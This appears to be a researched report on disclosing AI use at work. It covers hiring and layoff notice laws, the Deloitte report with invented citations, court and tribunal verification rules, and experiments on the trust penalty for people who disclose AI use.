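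Connecticut's test falls between the two but is hard to apply in cases like Dana's. Her committee saw the software's ranking alongside reports on all eight candidates. To know whether the ranking changed the outcome, someone would have to know how the committee would have voted without it, and the committee never held that vote. SB 947 partly solves this problem for dismissals by reversing the burden of proof. Once someone shows that the employer used software in the decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules.

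### A notice for the 400 applicants

An employer has to send its notice before the ranking exists, when nobody knows who will be in the top 40. All 400 people should therefore get the same text, and it should describe both outcomes:

> We use [product name] to rank applications for this job. It compares the work history, qualifications and answers on your application form with the job description, and uses no other information about you. We expect about 400 applications. A recruiter will read the 40 that the software ranks highest and interview about 8 people. If yours is not in the top 40, nobody will read it unless you ask, and the software's ranking will be the only reason we turn you down. We will tell you whether a person read your application. If nobody did, you have 14 days to ask for someone to read it, and we will keep two interview places open until then. You can also ask what lowered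 your ranking. You can send either request to Ana Ruiz in recruitment.

This covers Connecticut's six items in about 130 words. The two interview places matter because a second reading helps little once the company has filled the job.

The notice to a rejected applicant could then be an explanation:

> The software ranked your application 212th of 400, and nobody read it. It gave most weight to experience with claims systems, and your form listed none. With two years of that experience, you would have ranked about 35th.

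An applicant who has used claims systems for six years but described them under another name now knows what went wrong.

Under the GDPR, an employer that publishes such a notice still needs one of the exceptions that allow solely automated decisions. EU data protection authorities have suggested that automated sifting may be necessary for a contract when tens of thousands of people apply. That would be hard to argue for 400 applications, which one recruiter could read in about 33 hours at five minutes each. A European employer that copied this notice might therefore be admitting to a breach, which helps explain why companies prefer to say that a human made the decision. Such an employer would do better to have someone read the applications.

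### Layoffs "caused by AI"

The federal WARN Act requires large employers to give advance notice of mass layoffs, and several states have their own versions. A California Assembly analysis of Senate Bill 951 noted that existing rules do not specifically require employers to identify AI as the cause. Three states now ask employers whether AI was a cause.

| State | From | What the employer must disclose |
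|---|---|---|
| New York | 2025 | A checkbox on the state's layoff form asks whether the layoffs are related to AI |
| Connecticut | October 1, 2026 | Whether the layoffs "are related to" its use of AI or another technological change |
| California | January 1, 2027 | Details of layoffs caused "in whole or in substantial part" by AI or other automation that replaces jobs |

Giella says California's act takes effect in July 2027, but the text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) sets no date, so the usual rule applies and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The confusion probably comes from SB 947, which the governor signed the same day and which starts on July 1, 2027. The act's text is a more reliable source than the summary at the top of the GovBuddy page, which still describes an early draft with 90 days' notice.

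California requires the most disclosure. The notice must be headed "This notice is for a technology displacement". The employer must give the number, occupations and locations of the layoffs substantially due to automation, the type of technology, and the tasks it will take over. Both workers and the state receive this information, whereas Connecticut's disclosure goes only to its Labor Department. California will publish summaries of the notices and a statewide total every quarter.

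The act adds these details to layoff notices employers already have to give, but does not require notice of additional layoffs. It covers workplaces with at least 75 employees, usually when 50 or more lose their jobs within 30 days, so a company that lays off 49 people because of AI would usually not have to give notice.

The cause of a layoff was the hardest part to define, and legislators changed the wording repeatedly. An early draft covered jobs eliminated "in whole or primarily" by AI, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. The June version covered only layoffs caused "in whole" by it, Reuters (2026) reported. Few layoffs have a single cause, so almost any employer could have avoided that version by pointing to a weak quarter. The final act uses "in whole or in substantial part" but does not define "substantial".

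An invented example shows why the question is hard however it is worded. An insurer has 300 claims handlers. The number of claims falls by 10%, and new software does 20% of the work on each remaining claim. The company now needs 216 handlers and dismisses 84.

The software accounts for 54 of the 84 lost jobs if the calculation starts with the drop in claims, and for 60 if it starts with the software. The drop in claims accounts for the rest. Both calculations are correct, but the California notice requires one number. No one can identify which of the dismissed workers lost their jobs to the software, either.

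The three phrases would also give different results for this insurer. AI did not cause the layoffs "in whole", but it probably caused them "in substantial part", and they are certainly "related to" its use.

Other cases are even harder to classify. Some companies lay people off to pay for AI projects. Those layoffs are arguably "related to" the use of AI, but California's wording seems to exclude them because no software has replaced the jobs. Other companies cut jobs now because they expect AI to do the work next year. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed about New York's rule, said that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

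Employers also have reasons to tell different audiences different things about AI's role in job cuts. Blaming AI can make a shrinking company look modern to investors, while saying so on a state form may bring questions from regulators and unions. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 US job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of all cuts. That figure measures what companies announce, but Giella found that no New York notice cited AI in the year after the state changed its rule.

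Layoff notices also don't cover jobs that disappear without a layoff. If the insurer stopped replacing handlers who left, it could reach 216 in a few years without filing anything. CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) shows that earlier versions of the bill would have required notice when a company permanently stopped hiring for a job because of AI, and would have given displaced workers at larger companies the first chance at other jobs there. The legislature dropped both provisions and asked the state's Employment Development Department to report by January 2028 on how AI affects hiring. The report may include advice on whether to require notices of hiring stops.

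### What workers want to know, and whether notices change anything

Surveys show more about which uses of AI people accept than about what they want in a notice. In *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023), the Pew Research Center found that 71% of US adults opposed letting AI make the final hiring decision, while 41% opposed letting it review applications. This suggests that a notice should describe what the software does at each stage, because "we use AI in recruitment" could mean either use.

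In the same Pew survey, 66% said they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions. Notices probably drive away a smaller share of applicants than that, because someone who needs a job can't easily turn down every employer that uses common software. The survey is also from the end of 2022, when few people had used a chatbot.

Experiments show that telling people about AI changes their behavior, though not always in the way the survey suggests. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2023) found that the gap between men's and women's application completion rates for technology jobs narrowed when AI assessed the applicants. Their survey evidence suggests that women expected more bias from human evaluators, so a notice about AI can reassure some applicants.

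A notice can also change how people present themselves. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports that, across studies with more than 13,000 participants, people who believed AI was assessing them stressed their analytical qualities and played down their intuition and emotions, guessing at which qualities would score well. An employer hiring a nurse or a claims handler might therefore see less of the empathy it was looking for because its notice mentioned AI. Listing what the software assesses would leave applicants less to guess, although these studies did not test this.

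These results concern what people do before a decision. Much less research follows people who have received a notice to find out whether they asked for an explanation, corrected an error or got a different result. Those outcomes depend on what the notice lets them do. An applicant who reads New York City's required notice can ask for another selection process, but the employer can refuse. The draft notice above should work better because it offers a human reading and a deadline, but nobody has tested it.

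### Employers' objections

Employers object to the cost first. CBIA's *Senate Passes Sweeping AI Mandates* (2026), from Connecticut's main business association, complains of "costly new compliance obligations" for companies that use AI in hiring. Much of the cost is in finding out what the software does, and an employer that doesn't know which data its ranking tool uses has a larger problem than writing a notice. A company that recruits in several states does face notice rules with different triggers, dates and contents, but it can send one notice everywhere that meets the strictest rules.

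CBIA also warns of more lawsuits. Only Connecticut's attorney general can enforce the notice duties, and through the end of 2027 the office may first give employers 60 days to fix a violation. Individuals can't sue over a missing notice, but they can still bring discrimination complaints, and under the act using the software is no defense. Notices might prompt some of those complaints by telling people that software was involved, which is one of the reasons to require them.

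Another worry is that applicants will game the system once they know what it looks for. Someone who learns that the software counts a phrase can add it. This is a good reason not to publish the exact weight of each criterion before a hiring round. It is a weaker reason to hide the criteria, because applicants already tailor their letters to job advertisements. The worry hardly applies to an explanation given after the decision, unless the employer reuses the test.

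The strongest objection is that a notice for every scheduling tool and search filter would cause the same fatigue as too many labels. Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier version of SB 947 in 2025, and Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act* cites his concern about "unfocused notification". The current bill addresses that concern by requiring a notice only when an employer has relied mainly on software to discipline or dismiss someone. But a notice that arrives with the dismissal comes too late for the worker to correct the data. Connecticut limits notices to decisions that matter, which keeps them useful without delaying them until after the harm.

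### Telling unions and works councils

Employers can also avoid overloading individuals by giving them the short version and sending the details to people who have time to study them. In many European countries, employees elect a works council that the employer must inform or consult about changes at work. Adams-Prassl, in *Regulating AI at Work*, argues that employers should inform worker representatives as well as individuals. Few applicants would read all eleven items in his proposed notice, but a union's technical adviser might. The items include the software's inputs, their weightings, and the competence and authority of the people involved.

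Representatives can also see patterns that no individual can. Suppose the software ranks people lower if they have worked part-time. Each part-time worker who misses a promotion knows only their own result, and may assume the other candidates were stronger. A union with the rankings from ten promotion rounds could see the pattern. Adams-Prassl proposes giving representatives access to individual data if the people concerned consent, answers to their questions within a month, and the right to bring claims on behalf of a group.

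Employers can also consult representatives before buying the software, whereas an individual notice usually arrives afterward, when workers can only accept it or leave. Adams-Prassl wants employers to consult representatives on both its purchase and its configuration. He cites the British telecommunications company BT, which designed a system for assigning repair jobs with input from the engineers it would schedule. The system matched workers to jobs more accurately and still let them influence their schedules. This one case doesn't prove that consultation caused the success, but it does show that a system designed with workers' input can succeed.

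Some laws already require disclosure to workers' representatives. Spain requires employers to tell them how algorithms work if those algorithms affect working conditions or access to jobs. EU rules give similar rights to representatives of people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders, and Article 26(7) of the AI Act will require notice to representatives in other workplaces.

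US states have gone less far. The Connecticut bill that used the word "assists" would also have made employers' use of AI a subject of collective bargaining, according to BillTrack50 (2026), but the state passed the other act. The Senate removed that act's provision on AI and state employees' bargaining agreements, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026). California's SB 947 instead lets a union waive the bill's protections, but only in an agreement that does so explicitly and itself protects workers from management by algorithm.

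Employers may fear that representatives will leak trade secrets, but confidentiality terms can address this, and works councils already handle sensitive plans such as closures. Employers may also fear that representatives will delay every software update. This is a fair concern for minor updates, so a sensible rule would require employers to provide new information only when a change could affect people's pay, jobs or conditions.

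Collective disclosure helps Dana more than it helps the 400 applicants. She may have a union or works council that could ask for the rankings of all eight candidates. Outside applicants have no representative at her company, and many US workers have none at their own employer either. The 360 people whose applications nobody read may receive no notice other than the individual one.

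## Telling decision-makers that AI shaped what they are reading

A recruiter who reads only the 40 applications that software ranked highest out of 400 needs information about the software. She can judge those 40, but she can't tell whether a better one was ranked 41st. A client, judge, clinician or minister who acts on AI-assisted material also can't see what the AI left out, and may have to defend the decision later.

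When AI has shaped a document, decision-makers need to know which claims a person checked, what the AI left out or ranked low, how certain the main points are, and who vouches for the result. A label such as "Prepared with AI assistance" doesn't give them any of this information.

Omissions are the hardest errors to notice. Suppose a doctor reads an AI summary of a patient's 200-page record. Every sentence may be correct, so checking each one would not reveal that the AI had left out a bad drug reaction in 2009. A note that a nurse had searched the full record for drug reactions would help the doctor far more than a note that AI wrote the summary.

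Readers find it hard to judge how certain a chatbot's claim is because a chatbot can state a guess in the same tone as a fact. They can do more with the basis for a claim than with a phrase like "high confidence". If a report says "We tested this on last month's orders", a director can ask whether last month was typical.

### The Deloitte report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review the computer system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, which governs penalties for jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department agreed that Deloitte could use specific AI tools to analyze the system's code. Deloitte delivered its final report on July 4, 2025, and the department published it.

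Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at Sydney University, found mistakes in the report and alerted the media, according to Fortune (2025). On August 22 a journalist asked the department about the mistakes. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that do not exist, and an article by another scholar that nobody could find. It also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment, according to *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025).

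On September 2 Deloitte told Australia's finance department that its staff had also used generative AI to summarize a legal case and to complete and format citations. It said this had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department objected that Deloitte had apologized for the errors without telling it that AI was the cause. Deloitte acknowledged that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI. The department demanded the return of the final installment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the price, and CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded it. In its apology of October 14, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

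A label saying only that AI was used would not have helped here. The department already knew that Deloitte was using AI for the code, but the errors were in the citations and the case summary. "Completing and formatting citations" also sounds like the clerical work that many disclosure policies exempt.

The corrected report may still mislead readers about how AI was used. Deloitte wrote in its letter listing the changes that the methodology now recorded the agreed use of AI for the technical work. It listed no such addition about the citations or the case summary. If the list is complete, readers of the new version learn about the AI use that the client approved but not about the uses that probably caused the errors.

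Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. That may be true, but the department could not confirm it until someone had checked the sources. One source was a real article by Terry Carney, which the report cited under a false title to support principles for the system's design. According to the journalist's inquiry, the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare. Looking up the title would have shown that it was false, but someone had to read the article to judge whether it supported those principles.

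### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. People may act on a wrong answer, or they may miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a doctor trusts a summary that omits a drug reaction.

AI can mislead experts too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggested rating was wrong for 12 of the mammograms. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. All of them believed the suggestions came from AI, so disclosure alone did not protect them from wrong suggestions.

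Nobody has shown that automation bias caused the errors in the Deloitte report, and people in a hurry also fail to check citations when no AI is involved. But automation bias is likely to affect citation checks, because an invented citation has a plausible title, a real scholar's name and page numbers.

### What knowing the source does

Researchers usually test the effect of an AI label by giving everyone the same advice under different names. The results go in both directions.

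Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that a label can increase reliance. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, showed them advice, and let them change their guess. Some heard that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The researchers measured how far each person moved toward the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

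Someone who first guesses 70 kg, reads advice of 80 kg and settles on 74.5 kg has moved 45% of the way to the advice, which is a weight on advice of 0.45. The average weight was 0.45 for advice from the algorithm and 0.30 for advice from other people.

In medicine, Reis, Reis and Kunde found the reverse in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024). In two studies with 2,280 participants in total, everyone read the same answers to patients' questions, labelled as coming from AI, a doctor, or a doctor using AI. People who thought AI was involved, with or without a doctor, rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic and were less willing to follow it. They were judging advice to imagined patients, though, and had no symptoms of their own.

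A third experiment comes closest to the situation of a minister reading a briefing. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The arguments moved participants' views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference to this effect, although 94.6% of the participants who saw one believed it.

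The type of task may explain why the results differ. People may expect a computer to be good at estimating a weight and a doctor to be better at understanding a patient, but they can assess a policy argument without thinking much about who wrote it. Whatever the reason, an employer can't assume that an AI label will make readers more careful.

Making readers more cautious would not be enough, because a reader who trusts everything in a labeled report 20% less will doubt its correct figures as much as its invented ones.

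The order in which decision-makers see information may matter more than whether it carries an AI label. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people make decisions about meals with AI suggestions that were sometimes wrong. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the system required a step first, such as making their own decision, than when it showed the suggestion with an explanation. But they gave the most effective designs the worst ratings.

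### The Fair Work Commission's rule

The Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, hears unfair dismissal claims and other disputes, often from people without lawyers. *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims* (Hall & Wilcox, a law firm, 2026) reports that the Commission's workload rose by more than 70% in three years. Its president, Justice Adam Hatcher, attributes the rise mainly to generative AI. In a survey by the Commission's researchers, about 40% of applicants had used it. *Mopping up AI Slop* (Elachi, Kondilios and Bechara, 2026) explains that applicants who accepted its output without scrutiny tended to expect too much from weak cases.

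Since October 20, 2026, anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document for a case has had three duties, which Campbell (2026) sets out in *Fair Work Commission AI disclosure rules now in force for employers*:

1. State in the document that AI was used, and how.
2. Have a person check it, and declare that this has happened. Every fact and piece of evidence must exist, every case, law and article must exist and support the point, and every quotation must come from its stated source.
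3. If the document is a witness statement, make sure that it reflects the witness's own knowledge and words, and have the witness declare it true to the best of their knowledge.

Checking with a second AI tool does not count. The Fair Work Commission's draft *Guidance Note* (March 2026) explains that generative AI may confirm false information when asked about it, and directs people to reliable sources such as the official databases of cases and legislation. Using AI to check spelling or grammar or to format a document is exempt from all three duties.

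The draft would have let people meet the first duty with one fixed sentence, "GenAI was used in preparing this document". An applicant who used AI to translate her account from Vietnamese could have written the same sentence as one who used it to find legal precedents. The final version also requires people to describe the use, which is much more helpful to a reader deciding what to question.

Employers have the same duties as workers. Lawyers and other professional representatives must also link to every case they cite, and the Commission counts an employer's own HR advisers as professional representatives. If an adviser has a chatbot write a timeline of a dismissal from 300 emails, she must disclose that and check the entries herself. If a document breaks the rules, the Commission can disregard it, order costs or dismiss the case. Knowingly giving the Commission false information is a crime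 punishable by up to 12 months in prison.

The Commission also promised that disclosing AI use won't affect how it treats the merits of a document if the person has followed the rules. Everyone, whether or not they used AI, must complete the AI section of the Commission's updated forms and declare that they have checked the details, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Beware of using AI when preparing FWC cases* (2026).

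The rule works better against false claims than against omissions. A Fair Work Commission draft form has four boxes, for facts, legal sources, quotations and all other details. If the chatbot left out an email praising the dismissed worker, the HR adviser could honestly tick all four, because everything in the timeline would be true.

It is too early to know whether the rule works. Hall & Wilcox note that AI has its greatest influence when people decide whether to make a claim, and a statement attached to the claim comes too late to affect that decision.

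### Courts in the United States and England

US courts have no single rule. Ropes & Gray's *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*, a law firm's tracker, lists 145 entries that require disclosure, verification or both, 357 that suggest caution and 5 that prohibit AI. The requirements vary even among those that ask for something:

| Court or judge | What people filing documents must do |
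|---|---|
| 10th Circuit, a federal appeals court | Certify that a person verified every cited authority and quotation |
| Connecticut state courts | Independently verify citations, legal authorities and evidence that AI produced |
| New York state courts | Verify every citation and document the check, but no need to disclose AI |
| Cherokee County Superior Court, Georgia | Include a disclaimer if they used AI |
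| Judge Vaden, a federal judge | Name the tool and identify where in the filing they used it |
| Judge Olvera, a federal judge in Texas | Certify at the start of a case that they won't use AI to draft, or that a person will check what it drafts |

The 10th Circuit's rule, posted in November 2026, is the newest, and Henderson (2026) calls it unprecedented in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*. From the start of 2027, the court can strike a document, dismiss an appeal or impose financial penalties for violations. Sanctions in Connecticut can also end a case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026) covers New York's October guidance.

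Judges in Cherokee County began requiring AI disclaimers after a scandal over AI-drafted motions in a murder case (WSB-TV, *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers*, 2026). Judge Vaden's order is the most useful to a reader because the disclosure it requires shows which passages to examine (Ballard Spahr, 2024). Judge Olvera's certificate (quoted in Yeary, 2026) is weaker because lawyers sign it before they have written most of the filings, so it is only a promise to check them.

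Henderson also reports a count by the researcher Damien Charlotin, who found that the number of court cases involving invented citations fell worldwide in 2026. He credits greater awareness and better AI models. Court rules may have helped raise awareness, but the fall doesn't show that certificates work.

England's civil courts may soon have different AI disclosure rules for lawyers, witnesses and experts. In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, recommended that lawyers not have to declare AI use in their own documents, such as written arguments, if a named lawyer takes professional responsibility for them. Witnesses of fact, who testify to what they saw or did, would have to declare that AI had not "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements. Experts would have to describe their use of AI in enough detail for the other side to test their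 evidence. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that the council wants a new practice direction to put these recommendations into effect, so they are not yet rules.

### Whether existing duties are enough

The council's position on lawyers' documents reflects a broader argument that special disclosure is unnecessary. Lawyers already have a duty not to mislead the court, and in US federal courts anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have reasonably inquired into its facts and law. Judge Iain Johnston in Illinois simply reminds people of those duties, according to Ballard Spahr. An invented case misleads a judge just as much whether it came from a chatbot or a junior lawyer, and the penalty can be the same. The argument also applies at work, since an employee who submits false figures has done wrong however the figures were produced.

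Existing duties work best after someone has found the mistake. The Australian department recovered money because its contract required the report to meet professional standards, but those standards did not stop Deloitte from submitting invented sources. If Deloitte had disclosed that AI completed the citations and that nobody had checked them, an official could have asked for a check before publication.

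Many people also aren't bound by professional duties. The Commission's applicants are often workers representing themselves, who have no license to lose and may not know that chatbots invent cases. They need to be told what to check, and the Commission's form does that regardless of how useful the disclosure is to the other side.

The case for a separate disclosure is strongest for evidence. A judge can test a legal argument by reading the cases it cites, but a witness statement is valuable because the witness saw what happened and describes it in their own words. If a chatbot supplied the account, checking its accuracy doesn't restore that value.

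Office documents can resemble arguments or testimony. A warehouse memo is mostly argument, so the director mainly needs to know that its claims are sound. It might be enough for someone to check the memo well and put their name to it as the person responsible. The report on Dana is closer to testimony, because the committee wants the opinion of someone who has watched her work. Her manager should therefore disclose a chatbot's influence on his rating, even if every fact in the report is right.

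### Certificates, marks and cover notes

An employer has three ways to tell decision-makers about AI's part in the work. A certificate of verification is a signed statement that someone has checked the work in a specified way. Marks, like the yellow cells in the warehouse report, show which claims no one has checked. A cover note explains in a few sentences which judgments people made and how far they checked the rest.

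| Practice | What the reader learns | Where it fits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Someone accepts responsibility for a defined check | Many similar documents, with a penalty for false statements | People sign without checking, and readers relax |
| Marks | Which claims to question | Figures, citations and drafts | Someone removes the marks without checking, and nothing marks an omission |
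| Cover note | Who made the main judgments, and what remains uncertain | A single important decision | It takes time and thought, and a writer can make weak work sound careful |

Marks would probably have worked best for the Deloitte report. Each citation that AI had completed would have stayed highlighted until someone opened the source, so a citation to an invented book would have remained highlighted. A certificate might have prompted the same check, but a busy partner might also have signed it without checking. A cover note could have disclosed the AI-written case summary, but it would have been a clumsy place to list dozens of footnotes.

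The certificate can also lead readers to accept a signature without checking it, a version of automation bias. Certificates should therefore state what the signer checked. "I opened every source and read the passage we cite" is harder to sign falsely, and easier to test, than "I have reviewed this document".

A reader who uses AI may never see any of the three. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) describes a survey in which more than 60% of 112 US federal judges had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work. If a director has a chatbot condense a 30-page report, the summary may omit a warning that nobody had checked section 3. Report writers can reduce this risk by repeating the warning beside the claim it concerns.

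### A cover note for one board paper

Suppose the board of a housing association has to choose a company to maintain its boilers. Eleven companies have submitted bids totaling about 900 pages. Lena Hughes, the head of procurement, has a chatbot compare them and suggest a shortlist of four, then writes a paper for the board with this note at the front:

> I recommend Northgate, at £2.4 million over three years. Calder is £90,000 cheaper, but it has broken gas safety rules twice since 2023, and I gave that more weight than the saving. The board may see it differently.
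>
> AI read all 11 bids, compared them on price, safety and response time, and suggested four for the shortlist. I checked every figure for those four against the bids and phoned two of Northgate's clients.
>
> AI ranked the other seven bids lower. I read two of them and found that it had missed a discount in one, though not one large enough to change the shortlist. Nobody has read the other five.
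>
> The prices are fixed. The number of call-outs is an estimate from last winter, which was mild.
>
> I answer for this paper. Lena Hughes, head of procurement

The board can disagree with Hughes about safety and price without knowing anything about AI, because she has stated that choice as her own. A careful member would also ask about the five bids she hasn't read, since the chatbot made a mistake about one of the two she did read. The bids are roughly 80 pages each, so she could probably read the other five in a couple of days, which is a small amount of work for a £2.4 million contract.

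Before sending the paper, Hughes could also ask the members how they would rank price, safety and response time. They would then have their own opinions to compare with her recommendation and the chatbot's shortlist.

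## What disclosing costs the person who does it

Lena Hughes's cover note helps the board question her recommendation, but it may also lower the board's opinion of her. The board now knows that a chatbot compared the bids and that she didn't read five of them. If she had done the same work and not disclosed this, she would probably have looked more thorough.

### Thirteen experiments on trust

*The transparency dilemma*, a 2025 paper by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants in all. In every experiment, participants had less trust in people and organizations that disclosed using AI than in those that didn't. The tasks ranged from writing to analysis to art, and the disclosers included supervisors, subordinates, professors and investment funds.

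Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives the size of the loss in three cases.

| Who disclosed using AI | Who judged them | Loss of trust |
|---|---|---|
| A professor, for grading | Students | 16% |
| A firm, in its advertisements | Investors | 18% |
| A graphic designer | Clients | 20% |

These figures describe how much trust people had, so a 20% loss doesn't mean that one client in five walked away.

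In the experiments, trust fell even when participants read that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed the AI's output. Some wording may reduce this penalty, but none of the wording tested removed it. Trust also fell whether or not people already knew that AI was involved, and whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Participants who liked technology or thought AI was accurate penalized the disclosers less, but still penalized them.

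Trust fell most when someone else revealed the AI use, for instance with an AI detector. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, conclude that being upfront may be the better policy. For someone who cares only about their reputation, that depends on how likely they are to be caught. Suppose disclosure lowers trust by 16 points and exposure lowers it by 24. Staying silent then loses less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above two-thirds, and few office workers are that likely to be caught. The better reason to disclose is that the reader needs the information.

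### Why disclosure lowers trust

In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (*Social Psychology Quarterly*, 2026), Schilke and Reimann attribute the penalty to a loss of legitimacy, the sense that someone is acting properly for the setting. They divide legitimacy into three questions an observer might ask: whether using AI is a normal way to do the job, whether the person is committed to the job, and whether the work reflects the person's own judgment.

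They first asked 130 people to imagine an acquaintance in HR who mentions that she now uses ChatGPT to screen job applicants. The 76 who had concerns explained them in writing. Some thought the practice was unusual, some thought she was "taking the easy route", and some found it insincere. The questions defined each kind of legitimacy beforehand, which probably steered people toward these answers.

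In an experiment, 94 people imagined working at a warehouse where the managing director sent a coworker a termination notice. Half of them saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT. Their average trust in him was 2.38, compared with 2.81 in the other group (*d* = 0.46). If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who hadn't seen that he used ChatGPT would trust him more about 63% of the time.

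The statistical analysis fits a sequence in which people first find the AI use abnormal, then doubt the director's commitment and sincerity, and finally trust him less. But the researchers measured these opinions without manipulating them, so the order is uncertain. The participants were also judging a stranger, and many people would want a manager to write a dismissal letter himself.

If the explanation is right, the penalty should fade once AI use seems normal, because nothing would prompt people to ask the other two questions.

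### How colleagues judge AI users

Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, studied the related penalty for using AI itself in four preregistered experiments with 4,439 participants. Participants learned about the AI use from a description, so no one had to disclose it.

In one experiment described in *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025), 497 people imagined using either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard at work. Those who imagined using AI expected others to see them as lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and were less willing to mention the tool. In another, 1,215 people read about employees who had received help from AI, help from a coworker or no help at all. They rated the AI users as the laziest and least competent, as the first group had expected. A general dislike of people who get help can't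 explain this, because employees helped by a coworker were rated better.

The researchers then had 1,718 people act as hiring managers, with pay that depended on how well their chosen candidate had done a task. Managers who didn't use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't either, while managers who often used it tended to prefer candidates who used it daily. In the last experiment, the penalty disappeared for a digital task that clearly suited AI, such as sending personalized emails, and AI users seemed slightly better suited to the task.

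Colleagues may also act on these opinions. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* found that people were less inclined to help coworkers who worked with AI, because they saw those coworkers as dependent on it. Someone who discloses AI use could therefore lose help with the parts of the job that AI can't do.

### Whether the penalty is shrinking

Several studies of identical work suggest that the penalty depends heavily on who is judging. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) found that engineers reviewing the same code rated its author's competence 9% lower if they believed the author had used AI. Nearly all of the drop came from reviewers who didn't use AI themselves, whose ratings fell by *d* = 0.46, compared with 0.02 among those who did. Only 41% of the company's engineers had adopted AI.

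Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, repeated the test in late 2025 with 447 software engineers at Microsoft, 97.8% of whom used AI to write code. Each engineer reviewed four pieces of code, with a line in the commit message stating whether the author had used AI. The line made no detectable difference to ratings of the code or its author. The estimated effect on perceived competence was *d* = −0.07, which could easily be chance, and the study was large enough to detect a penalty like the one Acar and colleagues had reported.

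The study's weak point is that some engineers may not have noticed the line disclosing AI use. They mentioned AI in their feedback on 28 of 238 reviews labeled as AI-assisted and 7 of 236 others, so some did notice, but the researchers didn't check whether each participant had. The engineers also said they were very comfortable disclosing their own AI use, which may be unusual outside technology companies.

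Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* gives a less hopeful result from spring 2026. The company, which sells workplace software, had 961 US knowledge workers evaluate the same email summarizing a business proposal. When a note disclosed AI use, they were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the writer for a prominent project. Atlassian also reports that they rated the writer 10 times lazier, but that ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying percentages, since 20% against 2% would produce it.

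| Study | Who judged | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *The transparency dilemma* | More than 5,000 people in varied roles | Present throughout, smaller among people who like technology |
| Reif and colleagues | Online participants | Present, but absent among frequent AI users |
| Acar and colleagues | Engineers at a company where 41% used AI | 9% on competence, almost none among AI users |
| Butler and colleagues | Microsoft engineers, almost all AI users | None detected |
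| Atlassian | US knowledge workers in 2026 | 24 points on recommendations, smaller where employers celebrate AI |

Widespread use alone doesn't seem to remove the penalty. In a survey that Atlassian ran alongside its experiment, 94% of knowledge workers had used AI, yet the experiment still found a large penalty. Someone who uses AI for their own email may still look down on a colleague who does the same. At Microsoft, which sells AI, engineers used it for the task they were judging.

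Familiarity with AI doesn't always reduce the penalty either. *The transparency dilemma* found a penalty among frequent users, where Reif and colleagues found none. *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, a study of family doctors' advertisements with 1,030 participants, found that people rated doctors who used AI as less warm and less competent. The effect was stronger among younger participants, even though younger people usually use AI more. But patients and coworkers want different things, and a patient who often uses a chatbot may still value a doctor's personal attention.

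### Who pays most

The evidence is mixed on whether the penalty is larger for some groups. Acar and colleagues found a larger penalty for women and older workers. Reif and colleagues varied age, gender and occupation across 384 descriptions of employees and found the same penalty for all. In the study of doctors, the doctor's own demographics made little difference.

One possible explanation is that AI use does more harm to people in groups whose ability reviewers already doubt. Butler and colleagues cite an analysis of more than two million code reviews at Google that found women, older and non-white engineers received more pushback than others. Engineers whose competence colleagues already question have more to lose by admitting they used AI. Neither the doctors' study nor the online descriptions reproduced that setting.

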